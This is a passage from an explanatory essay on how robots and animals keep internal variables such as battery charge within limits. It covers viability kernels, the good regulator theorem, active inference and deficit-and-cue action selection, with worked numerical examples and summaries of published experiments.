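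An estimate based on a timer becomes less accurate over time. If loads and hills make the robot use anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8 points a minute, it has between 28 and 52 points left after 40 minutes and between 1 and 34 after 55. With only a timer, it has to plan for the worst case and turn back early. One commenter on the blog post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the similar example of a robot that estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned, and another points out that errors in such an estimate can accumulate. A dishwasher can run on a fixed programme because conditions vary much less from one wash to the next.

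Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on what sensing can add. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Their theorem compares a controller that senses the system with one that acts blindly:

largest reduction in entropy with sensing ≤ largest reduction without sensing + information sensed

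Each bit a controller senses can thus remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could remove without sensing. In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't sense the state leaves it as uncertain as before. One that can sense it flips the system whenever it is in state 1, so the system always ends in state 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

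The controller would not need a reading if it had an action that sent both states to 0. Charging until full is such an action, because it brings the battery to 100 points from any starting level. The robot without a gauge could therefore stay safe by always charging, and the need for sensing depends partly on which actions are available. But the theorem concerns only uncertainty, and being certain that the battery is full does not improve the score of a robot that never delivers anything.

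### Regulation outside the policy

A circuit can also protect the battery without involving the policy. A relay at the junction that blocks the road to work when the voltage is low would raise the always-working robot from −45 a visit to 5. The learned policy would still neither sense the battery nor give it weight, but the robot as a whole would do both, because the relay senses the voltage and the designer set its threshold to prevent breakdowns. Internal variables must therefore be sensed and given weight somewhere in the agent, but not necessarily in the policy.

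The agent also does not always have to sense the regulated variable itself. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain contains a centre that increases heat production when the blood cools, but this centre works only as a reserve. The skin detects the cold air first, and the cow starts producing heat before its blood temperature falls. In the experiment they describe, the brain's temperature rose.

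Conant and Ashby considered correcting errors after the fact a primitive and inferior method, because it can't begin until an error has occurred. The cow in their example still keeps this method in reserve. A robot that sees a steep hill ahead can charge before it climbs, but seeing the hill won't reveal that an old battery has started to lose charge overnight.

### Sensors that err

Most real gauges are sometimes wrong. Suppose the junction robot's gauge reads correctly with probability a, whichever state the battery is in. When it shows "high", working is worth 10a − 100(1 − a) on average, which is positive only if a is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A gauge that is right 90 per cent of the time is worthless here, because the robot should still charge on every visit. It supplies about 0.53 bits of information per visit, by the measure that Touchette and Lloyd used, but none of that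 information changes a decision. The robot averages 2.25 a visit with a gauge that is right 95 per cent of the time, and 4.45 with one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

The direction of the errors also matters. A gauge that always reads a low battery correctly but reads a high one as low 30 per cent of the time is right on only 85 per cent of visits. It still yields an average of 3.5, because its errors cause missed jobs rather than breakdowns.

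An agent can also misjudge what an action will do to an internal variable. In their later paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much a food will reduce a need before digesting it. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so animals overestimate how much it will reduce their need and seek it out. A robot rewarded for touching the dock's contacts could be misled in the same way if dirt on the contacts blocked the current. Keramati and Gutkin leave noise in how animals sense their internal state to future work, and suggest that including it might help explain disorders of self-perception such as anorexia nervosa.

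In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated forager noisy readings of its internal state. The forager lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its food and water levels started full and fell by one each step, and it died if either reached zero. It also had a suffocation level, which fell on water tiles but couldn't kill it, and a fourth internal signal that never changed. Each internal reading was correct with some probability and otherwise showed one of the wrong levels at random. The four probabilities could add up to at most 2.6, so at that limit, making one reading more accurate meant making others less accurate.

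One version of the forager spread this budget evenly, which made every reading 65 per cent reliable. Another raised the reliability to 90 per cent for whichever need it estimated to be most urgent and left the others at about 57 per cent. Across 11 layouts, the even version survived all 60 steps in 19.9 per cent of trials and the selective version in 41.4 per cent. Even a planner that knew how the environment actually worked survived in only about 66 per cent. Making the least urgent reading more reliable did worse than spreading the budget evenly.

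All versions had the same preference for keeping each need fully met, so the experiment varied the sensing while holding the weight constant. It complements the experiment with the coupled partners, where the weight accounted for most of the difference.

Grimbly and colleagues also separated two uses of a more precise reading. The forager used its readings to update its beliefs about its body, and used their expected reliability to compare plans. If the planner had to treat all readings as equally imprecise, about half of the advantage disappeared, even though the beliefs still benefited from the more precise reading. Making the right reading more precise mattered more when the main need changed. On easy layouts where hunger dominated, always attending to hunger did as well as the selective rule, at 83 per cent survival. When the main need alternated between food and water, the selective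 rule was ahead by 23.5 percentage points.

### The good regulator theorem

Some writers on regulation make the stronger claim that an agent must contain a model of whatever it regulates. They usually cite the theorem that Conant and Ashby summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Keramati and Gutkin, for instance, take it to imply that an animal has to learn an explicit or implicit model of its environment to regulate its internal variables.

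The theorem concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. A regulator succeeds if it minimises the entropy of the outcome. Suppose the system is the robot's battery, which is equally likely to be high or low, and the outcome is whether the robot ends up running or stranded. On a high battery it always ends up running, and on a low battery it chooses between charging and working with equal probability. Overall, it ends up running three times in four, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits. If it favours charging when the battery is low, it ends up running more often and the entropy falls, reaching zero when it always charges.

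The same reasoning applies to any state in which a regulator mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes such actions. It may still alternate between actions that lead to the same outcome, but it could keep just one of them without loss. It would then assign one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model.

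The theorem proves much less than the slogan suggests. The rule "work if high, charge if low" counts as a model although it predicts nothing. "Always charge" also counts, and it needs no gauge because it assigns the same action to every state. The theorem therefore cannot show that a regulator must sense anything. Its proof assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the system's exact state, which partial observability rules out.

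The proof also uses "good" in a weak sense, meaning that outcomes are predictable, whether or not anyone wants them. A robot that runs its battery flat on every trip has an outcome entropy of zero, so it counts as good. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, about 177 °C. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says their paper inspired later work, but that its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

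In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version without these assumptions that covers agents that regulate their own bodies. They start with a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of this set is closed, meaning that once agent and environment are inside it, they never leave. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the closed set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and what it senses.

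The robot with a timer illustrates this if we count the battery as part of the controller's environment. Suppose the robot leaves the dock with a full battery and always turns back in time. When the timer reads 30 minutes, the charge is between 46 and 64 points, and an observer can treat this range as the robot's belief about its battery. A minute later the range is 44.2 to 62.8 points, as it should be.

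Such a belief can also be trivial. A doorstop regulates the position of a door, so the theorem allows an observer to credit it with a model, but the doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator should begin with building a model, because many systems, like the doorstop, rely on the way the world already behaves.

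## Three meanings of staying within bounds

The designer of a regulator has to decide whether the agent should keep its internal variables as close as possible to their set points, keep them anywhere inside the viability zone, or maximize its chance of surviving. These aims usually lead to the same action, but they lead to different ones when an action that normally works very well occasionally ends in disaster.

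Suppose the delivery robot's battery pack works best at 25 °C and fails permanently at 45 °C. A simple fan (option A) always holds the pack at 30 °C, a deviation of 5 degrees. A stronger cooler (option B) holds it at 25 °C on 95 per cent of days, but on the other 5 per cent the cooler jams and the pack reaches 45 °C, a deviation of 20 degrees, and fails.

| Measure | A: fan | B: cooler | Better option |
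|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation | 5 | 1 | B |
| Mean squared deviation | 25 | 20 | B |
| Mean fourth power of deviation | 625 | 8,000 | A |
| Chance of surviving the day | 100% | 95% | A |

An agent that minimises its average distance from the set point therefore picks the cooler, and after 14 days it is more likely than not to have destroyed its battery. Squaring the deviations gives rare large ones more weight, but the agent still picks the cooler. It picks the fan only when the exponent is above about 2.16.

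Raising the exponent doesn't solve the problem in general. With fourth powers, the agent again prefers the cooler if it jams on fewer than one day in 256, even though the fan never destroys the battery. Like the can-collecting robot with its finite penalty, the agent accepts a risk of failure if it is small enough.

An agent that only has to stay inside the zone also picks the fan. Unlike an agent with a set point, it would gain nothing from a perfect cooler that never jammed, because 25 °C and 30 °C are both acceptable. But if every option carries some risk of leaving the zone, a strict requirement to stay inside rules them all out and gives the agent no way to choose between them. An agent that maximises its odds of survival can still choose a 1 per cent risk over a 10 per cent one.

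The odds depend on the period, however. Suppose one plan keeps the robot running for exactly 100 minutes, while another gives it an even chance of running for 1,000 minutes or failing at once. The first plan is better for surviving the next hour and the second is better for surviving the next five hours, so the designer has to choose the period.

### The viability kernel

A system can be inside the viability zone even when it can no longer avoid failure. The delivery robot runs normally with 25 points of charge, but if the only dock is a 20-minute drive away, it needs more than 30 points to get back. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within acceptable limits forever, so it excludes states like this one. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits the idea to Aubin's 1991 work. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025)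 points out that from any state outside the kernel, the system fails within a finite time whatever it does.

The kernel depends on the robot's location as well as its internal levels, and it cannot be computed separately for each variable. If hot motors force a ten-minute pause on the way to the dock, the robot needs more than 35 points of charge instead of 30, because it also uses charge while standing still.

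*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how to compute the kernel by elimination. The procedure starts with every combination of state and action that avoids immediate failure. It deletes each action that leads to a state with no remaining actions, then deletes any state left without actions, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor is at most three steps from its dock, uses one unit of charge per step, and fails at zero. If it is away from the dock with one unit left, it cannot avoid failing, so the starting list already omits those states. The first round deletes the states with two units at two or three steps from the dock, because every action leaves the robot away from the dock with one unit. The second round deletes the state with three units at three steps, and the third deletes nothing. In every remaining state, the robot has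 at least one more unit of charge than the number of steps to the dock.

A designer who stops the procedure early gets a set that is too large, because it still includes states that fail later. A viability domain is a safer approximation. It is a set of acceptable states in which the agent always has an action that keeps it in the set. One example is the set of states in which the delivery robot has at least twice the charge it needs to reach the dock. The kernel is the largest viability domain, so every other one lies inside it.

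A decision that takes an agent out of the kernel is dangerous, and the agent can make it long before any variable nears its limit. Suppose the robot is 20 minutes from the dock with 31 points of charge, and it drives one more minute away. It now has 29.5 points and needs more than 31.5 to return, so it can no longer save itself. If it stops there, all its internal variables will stay inside the viability zone for another 59 minutes, so a rule that reacts only when a variable nears its limit would react too late.

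Chance makes the kernel smaller, because the definition in *Viability of Future Actions* requires the agent to be able to avoid failure with probability one. If hills and loads can raise the robot's consumption to 1.8 points a minute, it needs more than 36 points when it is 20 minutes from the dock. If every minute carries some small risk of an unavoidable breakdown, the kernel is empty, and the designer has to compare odds of survival instead. When the kernel is not empty, an agent inside it can choose any action that keeps it there, so the robot can deliver parcels as long as it stays inside.

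### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an agent's drive can also be read as surprise:

drive = −ln p(H)

Here H is the internal state and p(H) is the probability of finding the organism in it. Less probable states have higher surprise. If p is a bell curve centred on the set point, surprise grows with the square of the deviation. For the battery pack, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, surprise is higher than at the set point by 0.5 at 30 °C and by 8 at 45 °C. The average increase is 0.5 with the fan and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 with the cooler, so an agent that minimises surprise still picks the cooler.

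The designer can give p a shape other than a bell curve. The bell curve makes 45 °C about 1/3,000 as probable as 25 °C, and the agent would pick the fan if another curve put that ratio below about 1/22,000. The designer can also choose a shape that describes a zone instead of a set point, by giving every state inside the zone the same probability and every state outside it almost none.

The formula does not specify what the probability p refers to. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* describes staying alive as continuing to occupy a characteristic region of states. For a healthy animal, these states are also good ones. But if p only recorded where an agent had spent its time, a robot whose battery had always been nearly flat would have high surprise when fully charged. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) avoids this problem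 by using a distribution of desired sensory states, which expresses a target.

The probability could also refer to survival. Yoshida and colleagues mention an interpretation in which the properties of drive are compatible with survival probability curves. Suppose drive is −ln of the chance of surviving the next day. Its sum over several days is then −ln of the chance of surviving them all, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With the cooler, drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051 a day. Over 14 days this adds up to 0.72, which corresponds to a 49 per cent chance of survival. An agent that minimised this total would pick the fan, whose drive is zero.

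### Active inference: preferences in place of reward

In active inference, a theory of behaviour associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent uses surprise to choose its actions. The agent has a model of how its actions and hidden conditions produce what it senses. Instead of a reward, it has a probability distribution that gives high probability to preferred states, such as a well-charged battery. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* describes this as casting rewards and costs as prior beliefs.

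In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the agent uses its observations to infer the hidden states that most probably produced them, the most probable policy given its preferences, and better parameters for its model. Exact inference is often too hard to compute, so the agent minimises variational free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise.

The agent compares actions by estimating their expected free energy, which combines risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how much the states it predicts differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how poorly its observations would reveal the hidden conditions. If two docks were equally likely to work, a robot would favour the one with a clear indicator light.

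In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested an agent that preferred all combinations of location and energy equally, except those with zero energy. It therefore had a zone but no set point. It lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, food restored 15, and the agent could store up to 30. At every step, each source had a 20 per cent chance of switching between full and empty. The agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it.

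The agent settled at one food source and stayed close to it, because this kept both risk and ambiguity low. How closely it stayed depended on a parameter that sets how random its choices are. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the choices less random, the agent survived longer but explored less. The spread of its visits fell from the equivalent of equal time in 15 of the 25 squares to the equivalent of equal time in two.

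They compared it with an agent that has no preferences and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. An agent with no energy can only stay where it is, so running out of energy ends all variety. This agent roamed when its energy was above about 15 units and headed for food when it was lower. At a setting where the two agents survived about equally long, the agent without preferences travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. An agent can therefore avoid a fatal limit even if nobody writes that limit into its preferences. A designer who cared only about survival would still choose the active inference agent with little randomness, because it lived longer.

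The best-known objection to active inference is the dark-room problem. As *the way you go depends a good deal on where you want* explains, a dark room holds very little information and so very little surprise, which seems to imply that every organism should seek one out. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the kind of organism. An animal in a dark room soon becomes hungry, and for an animal that normally eats, starvation is a very unlikely state. *The Problems with Prediction* points out that this reply requires explaining which surroundings the organism's actions lead it to occupy, and why they are not the dark room. The explanation must also cover why animals explore.

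The reply makes everything depend on the preferences, which raises the suspicion that they are rewards under another name. *Decision, Inference, and Information* gives a formula for converting one into the other:

preferred probability of an outcome ∝ exp(−k × cost)

The constant k sets how sharply the agent distinguishes low-cost outcomes from high-cost ones. Taking the logarithm recovers the cost, apart from a constant. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proves that, in a deterministic environment with discounting and no time limit, an agent that minimises expected free energy is equivalent to one that earns a reward of 1 at every step until it enters a state it can't leave, such as death, and 0 from then on.

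When outcomes are uncertain, even an agent that maximises that reward may not maximise its chance of survival. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-minute steps, a certain 100 minutes of running gives a discounted reward of about 63, while a gamble with equal chances of 1,000 minutes and immediate failure gives about 50 on average. The agent therefore takes the certain 100 minutes, although only the gamble could keep it running for five hours.

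Supporters accept that costs and preferences overlap, and *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* treats this redundancy as something to exploit. They can still point to the ambiguity term, which leads the agent to seek informative observations without a separate bonus for curiosity. This term answers the suspicion only in part, because it matters only when the agent is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin also see a practical difference. In their view, reward is redundant in the free-energy theory, but their own agent must compute reward to achieve homeostasis, so they can draw on decades of research into how animals learn from reward.

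*Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a different complaint, that the broader principle behind active inference makes no substantive claim that could turn out to be true or false, unlike the hypothesis that part of the mammalian brain performs approximate Bayesian inference. One commenter agreed that the principle merely restates physical laws, and thought it useful only if it makes their implications easier to reason about. This matters less for robots, since an engineer can test an active inference algorithm whatever the status of the principle.

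### Maximising the probability itself

In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control* (*Entropy*, November 2026), Moreno-Bote accepts that an agent should make its desired observations as probable as possible, but rejects the usual method, which maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. This bound is the negative of free energy. He instead maximises the probability directly under the agent's policy. A hidden Markov model is a chain of states that an observer can't see, each of which produces observations the observer can see. In the control version, the agent's actions influence the chain. Moreno-Bote shows that direct maximisation solves the original homeostatic problem better than maximising the bound does.

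Using a bound can change which option an agent chooses. Suppose one route has a 60 per cent chance of leaving the battery pack in its desired temperature range. Another is certain to do so if a bridge is open, as it is on 95 days in 100, but has only a one-in-a-million chance if the bridge is closed. The second route is more likely to leave the pack in range, at 95 per cent against 60. A simple lower bound averages the logarithm of the probability over the two states of the bridge. This gives −0.51 for the first route and −0.69 for the second, so the bound favours the first. The chance of success on closed days is so small that its large negative logarithm outweighs the second route's advantage on open days.

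The desired observations can be a single temperature or a range, so the reformulation applies to both set points and zones. It changes how the agent pursues its target, but the designer still chooses the target.

### Moving set points

A set point that suits ordinary days can be fatal on an unusual one. Suppose the delivery robot's dock is about to close for three hours, and the robot needs more than 90 points to last that long, even standing still. If it holds its charge at its set point of 80 until the dock closes, it runs out after 160 minutes. It should charge to almost 100 beforehand, even though that is above its set point.

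Such anticipation is called allostasis, which can also involve shifting the set point. Animals routinely anticipate their needs. For example, Keramati and Gutkin note that animals eat and drink before any detectable deficit and release insulin before a meal begins.

Fever is the usual example of a moving set point. Early in an infection, a person at 37 °C may shiver and reach for a blanket, which makes sense if the body is now regulating towards 39 °C.

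Yoshida and colleagues show that a fixed set point can also account for fever. An infection disturbs the body's immune signals, and a higher temperature helps bring them back to normal. An agent that minimises its total deviation over time may therefore accept a worse temperature for a while. Suppose the immune signals start 6 units from normal and recover by 1 unit a day without a fever. The daily deviations are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 21. Now suppose a two-day fever adds 2 units of temperature deviation a day but speeds up recovery to 3 units a day. The immune deviations are then 6 and 3, and the 4 units of temperature deviation bring the total to 13.

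The two accounts can predict the same behaviour, but they require different designs. If the set point moves, warming up reduces drive immediately, but the agent needs a mechanism that controls when the set point moves and how far. If the set point stays fixed, the agent doesn't need that mechanism, but warming up increases drive at first. The agent then has to learn that the fever helps later, and it must not discount the future so steeply that it ignores this benefit.

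Active inference can also handle moving targets. According to Sennesh and colleagues (2022), its early versions assigned probabilities to whole trajectories, much as an engineer might give a controller a target that changes over time. For the delivery robot, a trajectory could specify 80 points of charge on a normal afternoon and 100 just before the dock closes. Many later versions use fixed preferences, which correspond to ordinary set points or ranges.

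An agent that could move its set points freely could easily eliminate its drive. A robot with 5 points of charge could adopt 5 as its set point and have no deficit, even if it was about to run out of power. The designer therefore has to tie changes in the set point to something the agent can't redefine, such as the charge it needs to reach the dock.

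## Choosing actions from deficits and opportunities without a reward

An agent can also keep its internal variables within limits without a programmed reward, and without predicting anything or maximising a total over time. Since the 1990s, roboticists who draw on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, have built robots that measure their needs, sense their surroundings and do whatever is most pressing. Such a robot compares a few numbers several times a second and acts on the largest.

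Because an agent's needs directly affect its choice, it can act differently in the same surroundings. *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model* describes a simulated agent that could refill one of its energy stores by crossing a dangerous area or by taking a longer, safe route. The agent tended to take the safe route in 20 tests with a moderate shortage, but tended to cross the dangerous area in 20 tests with a severe one.

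### One turn of the loop

The robot repeats six steps:

1. It reads its internal variables.
2. It subtracts each reading from the set point to get a deficit.
3. It looks for cues, such as food in view.
4. It combines each deficit with the matching cue to get a motivation.
5. It lets the strongest motivation choose the behaviour.
6. It acts, and both the action and the passing of time change the variables.

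For the fourth step, Lewis and Cañamero, in *Hedonic quality or reward?* (2016), use this formula:

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is larger when the resource looks larger, which usually means that the resource is closer. The cue is zero when the robot sees nothing suitable. The parameter α sets how strongly cues affect motivation. Suppose a robot has a hunger of 40 and a thirst of 50, and sees food with a cue of 0.8 but no water. At α = 1, hunger gives a motivation of 40 + 40 × 1 × 0.8 = 72 and thirst gives 50, so the robot eats. At α = 0.2, hunger gives only 46.4, so the robot ignores the food and looks for water. The choice changes at α = 0.3125, where both motivations equal 50.

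The winning motivation controls a family of behaviours. Ethologists call those that meet the need, such as eating, consummatory, and those that make this possible, such as searching for food, appetitive. Lewis and Cañamero's robot eats if food is within reach. Otherwise it wanders, turning its head from side to side, until it sees a ball of the right colour, then walks towards it. It chooses again eight times a second and can run two behaviours at once if they don't need the same motors.

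A robot can use the loop even if it can't fetch anything for itself. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024), a robot called Reachy finds which of its needs is most urgent (thirst, hunger or curiosity), then makes one of a few babbling sounds. A person has to work out from the sound whether to offer it a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear.

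### Adding or multiplying

In *A Model for Combination of External and Internal Stimuli*, González Pérez, Negrete Martínez and colleagues reviewed ten earlier mechanisms for combining internal deficits with external cues and found that seven added the two. With addition, a strong enough cue can trigger an action that the agent hardly needs. With pure multiplication, a sated agent ignores food, but a starving agent that sees no food has no motivation to look for any.

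The table compares four rules on a scale where a deficit of 100 is fatal. The additive rules count a full cue as 50 points, and the threshold is 10.

| Rule | No hunger, food close by (deficit 0, cue 0.8) | Thirst, no water in view (deficit 50, cue 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit + 50 × cue | 40 | 50 |
| The same, but zero below the threshold | 0 | 50 |
| Deficit × cue | 0 | 0 |
| Deficit + deficit × cue | 0 | 50 |

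Under the first rule, a robot with no hunger would stop to eat whenever its thirst was below 40. The last rule, Lewis and Cañamero's with α = 1, avoids both faults. It also gives the same cue more weight as the need grows, whereas an additive cue adds the same number of points whether the robot is hungry or nearly sated.

*Learning the Selection of Actions for an Autonomous Social Robot* (Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs, 2011) uses the second rule for a robot called Maggie. A motivation is zero until its deficit reaches 10, and from then on it equals the deficit plus the cue. With the numbers in the table and food close by, the motivation would jump from 0 at a deficit of 9 to 50 at a deficit of 10. The jump is smaller in Maggie, where a cue such as audible music adds only 2 points.

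González Pérez and colleagues mixed multiplication and addition. Leaving out a feedback term that starts at zero, their rule is:

activation = need × (α + weighted sum of cues)

Here α multiplies the need instead of the cue, so a high α makes the agent depend less on what it sees. With one cue of weight 1, α = 1 gives the last rule in the table and α = 0 gives pure multiplication.

González Pérez and colleagues tried both ends of the range of α on a simulated agent that was very hungry and slightly thirsty, with water in view but no food. With α at 0, hunger produced no activation, so the agent went to drink while its hunger kept growing. With α near 1, hunger outweighed thirst and the agent went looking for food. They also proposed that a higher α shortens the time between food appearing and the first bite. They show only one path for each setting and give no timings, so the simulation illustrates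 the idea but doesn't really test it. In *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, Gershenson later had the agent adjust α by reinforcement learning.

Some behaviours should not depend on a need. In *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent*, by Gershenson García, González Pérez and Negrete Martínez, the agent avoids obstacles whatever its internal state. It explores when it is hungry or thirsty, even with no cue, but eats only when it is hungry and has food within reach. According to *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, a more recent robot, Mini, acts only when it has a considerable deficit and also perceives what it needs, such as water for thirst or a user for boredom. This rule suits a robot if the things it needs come to it, but a robot that had to find water would never start searching.

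### Two resources and the cost of switching

The standard test for these rules is the two-resource problem, in which an agent has two needs and two kinds of resource to meet them, but can't consume both at once. Spier and McFarland set it out in 1997. According to *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008), Spier and McFarland showed that a simple rule based on cue and deficit can solve it.

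A robot can still fail by dithering, or switching between needs so often that it satisfies neither. Suppose both deficits grow by 0.4 points a second, as they do in Lewis and Cañamero's robot, and food and water are 25 seconds apart. Each crossing adds 10 points to each deficit, and each bite or sip removes 10 points from one. A robot that takes one bite, crosses to the water, takes one sip and crosses back adds 20 points to each deficit and removes only 10. If it starts beside the food with both deficits at 50 and repeats this cycle, its thirst reaches 100 after 3 minutes and 45 seconds. It would break even with two bites or sips per visit, if we ignore the time it spends eating and drinking.

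The robot therefore needs some persistence, so that it keeps eating for a while after hunger stops being its largest deficit. It can also benefit from opportunism, which means taking an available resource even when another is more urgent. Lewis and Cañamero's formula produces both, because food in view raises the motivation to eat. If the food gives a cue of 1 and thirst stays at 50, the robot keeps eating until its hunger falls below 50/(1 + α), which is about 45 at α = 0.1 and about 31 at α = 0.6.

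The same figures determine when food will distract a robot on its way to water. At α = 0.6, this happens whenever its hunger is above 31. Raising α to make the robot finish its meals therefore also makes it easier to distract.

Another remedy is a latch, which Bryson (2008), in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, describes as two thresholds and one bit of memory. A robot might start eating when its hunger reaches 60 and continue until its hunger drops to 20. Between those levels, the bit records whether the robot is already eating, so the robot doesn't switch to another activity after a few bites.

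A strict latch works badly when something interrupts the agent. In Bryson's simulations of primates, a monkey that had almost finished grooming could lose its partner, spend five minutes pursuing another, and then need only five more seconds of grooming to be satisfied. Bryson's flexible latch makes the agent compare its needs again after an interruption. She scored each design by the time its agents had left for low-priority activities after meeting their basic needs. Both latches scored better than dithering, but when agents were interrupted, the strict latch was significantly less efficient than the flexible one.

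A delay in the body's response to food or water may have a similar effect. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* models mice choosing between food and water, with a delay of two simulated minutes before a reward changes the corresponding need. With such a delay, one mouthful of food can't immediately make thirst the stronger need, but the animal may also eat more than it requires before its hunger falls.

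Another approach imitates the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help to select actions. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* reports a 240-second run in which a robot never had more than one behaviour fully selected at a time. The robot began by seeking and following a wall while its simulated fear was high. At around 50 seconds, as fear fell and hunger rose, it switched quickly to looking for a cylinder.

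An agent can also persist in one behavior for too long. In *Assessing the Performance of Different Behavior Selection Architectures* (2005), Ho, Avila-Garcia and Nehaniv tested agents in a simulated landscape with a desert, mountains, a river and two seasons. The agents had to regulate energy, moisture, glucose and body temperature. Those that used the deficit-and-cue formula tended to stay in the river or lake and keep drinking even when they could move on, because the surrounding water kept its cue high. Ho and colleagues proposed temporarily switching off the cue's contribution when this happened.

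They also compared this winner-take-all rule with fixed thresholds, under which an agent keeps consuming a resource until it is full. The two kinds of agent lived about equally long. Fixed thresholds kept the variables at better levels on average, while winner-take-all kept them steadier.

Winner-take-all also ignores that one action can serve two needs. Eating an apple, for example, supplied both moisture and glucose. Ho and colleagues' third design scored each behaviour by multiplying every motivation it served by how fast it served it, and adding the results. Its success depended heavily on how nutritious the apples were. The agent ignored apples if they supplied moisture half as fast as water and glucose half as fast as mushrooms, and ate nothing else if they supplied both at the full rate. This is because half of thirst plus half of hunger never exceeds the larger of the two, while their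 full sum always does if both are above zero. Of the four ratios that Ho and colleagues tried, only 4 to 7 led the agent to use apples, mushrooms and water, and only then did it live about as long as agents with the other designs.

### How to score viability

Robots that last until the end of the experiment all get the same score for survival time, so researchers also measure how well each one kept its variables near their set points. For example, *First experiments relating behavior selection architectures to environmental complexity* (Cañamero, Avila-Garcia and Hafner, 2002) compared four designs on viability, life span and overall quality of life.

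The average deficit is easy to calculate but can mislead. A robot with deficits of 0 and 100 is dead and has an average of 50, while a living robot with deficits of 60 and 60 has an average of 60. Lewis and Cañamero prefer what they call geometric discomfort. For two needs it is:

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − first deficit) × (100 − second deficit))

The geometric discomfort is 100 for the dead robot and 60 for the living one. It reaches 100 only when some variable has reached its fatal limit, and it gives more weight to the larger deficit. For deficits of 20 and 80, it is 60, while the average is 50.

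They also record the variance between the deficits, and how often the robot attempts persistence or opportunism. The counts of persistence and opportunism include failed attempts, because a robot that chases food without reaching it still loses time it could have used to find water.

### The Nao experiments

Lewis and Cañamero used these scores to test different values of α on their ball-eating Nao, a commercial humanoid robot, in a walled arena two metres square. The robot never used up the balls. Without food or drink, a robot that started with both deficits at 20 would die after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

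The experiment compared three fixed values of α with one that varied. In the varying condition, a simulated pleasure hormone set α. Its background level kept α at 0.1. Each bite or sip that suddenly reduced a deficit released about 16 more units, enough to raise α by 0.16, and half of any excess over the background level disappeared every 3.3 seconds. Cues therefore had the most influence while the robot was eating or drinking. Each condition had ten runs, which lasted six minutes unless the robot died first.

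The first experiment used an open arena with four balls of each colour in easy view. In the second, a box stood in the middle of the arena, and all the food was in one area and all the drink in another, so the robot had to leave one resource to search for the other.

| Setting of α | Discomfort, open arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
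| 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Varying | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the open arena, and a higher α gave less discomfort there. In the divided arena, robots with α at 0.1 left each resource too early, and nearly all of them died. Those with α at 0.6 had the lowest discomfort but died more often than those at 0.35. Lewis and Cañamero attribute the additional deaths to greater variance. A robot that keeps reducing its smaller deficit lowers its average deficit while the larger one approaches the limit, and the robot dies if any one variable reaches its limit.

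The explanation is plausible, but with ten runs per setting, the difference between two deaths and four could easily be chance. The difference between nine and two is much less likely to be chance, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that some persistence is necessary than that too much is dangerous.

Varying α did not give the best survival, but it let the robot persist about as much as with α fixed at 0.35 while being opportunistic only about as often as with α fixed at 0.1. No fixed value could do this, because raising a fixed α increases both persistence and opportunism. Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone for performance, and a better setting might improve survival, though they didn't test that.

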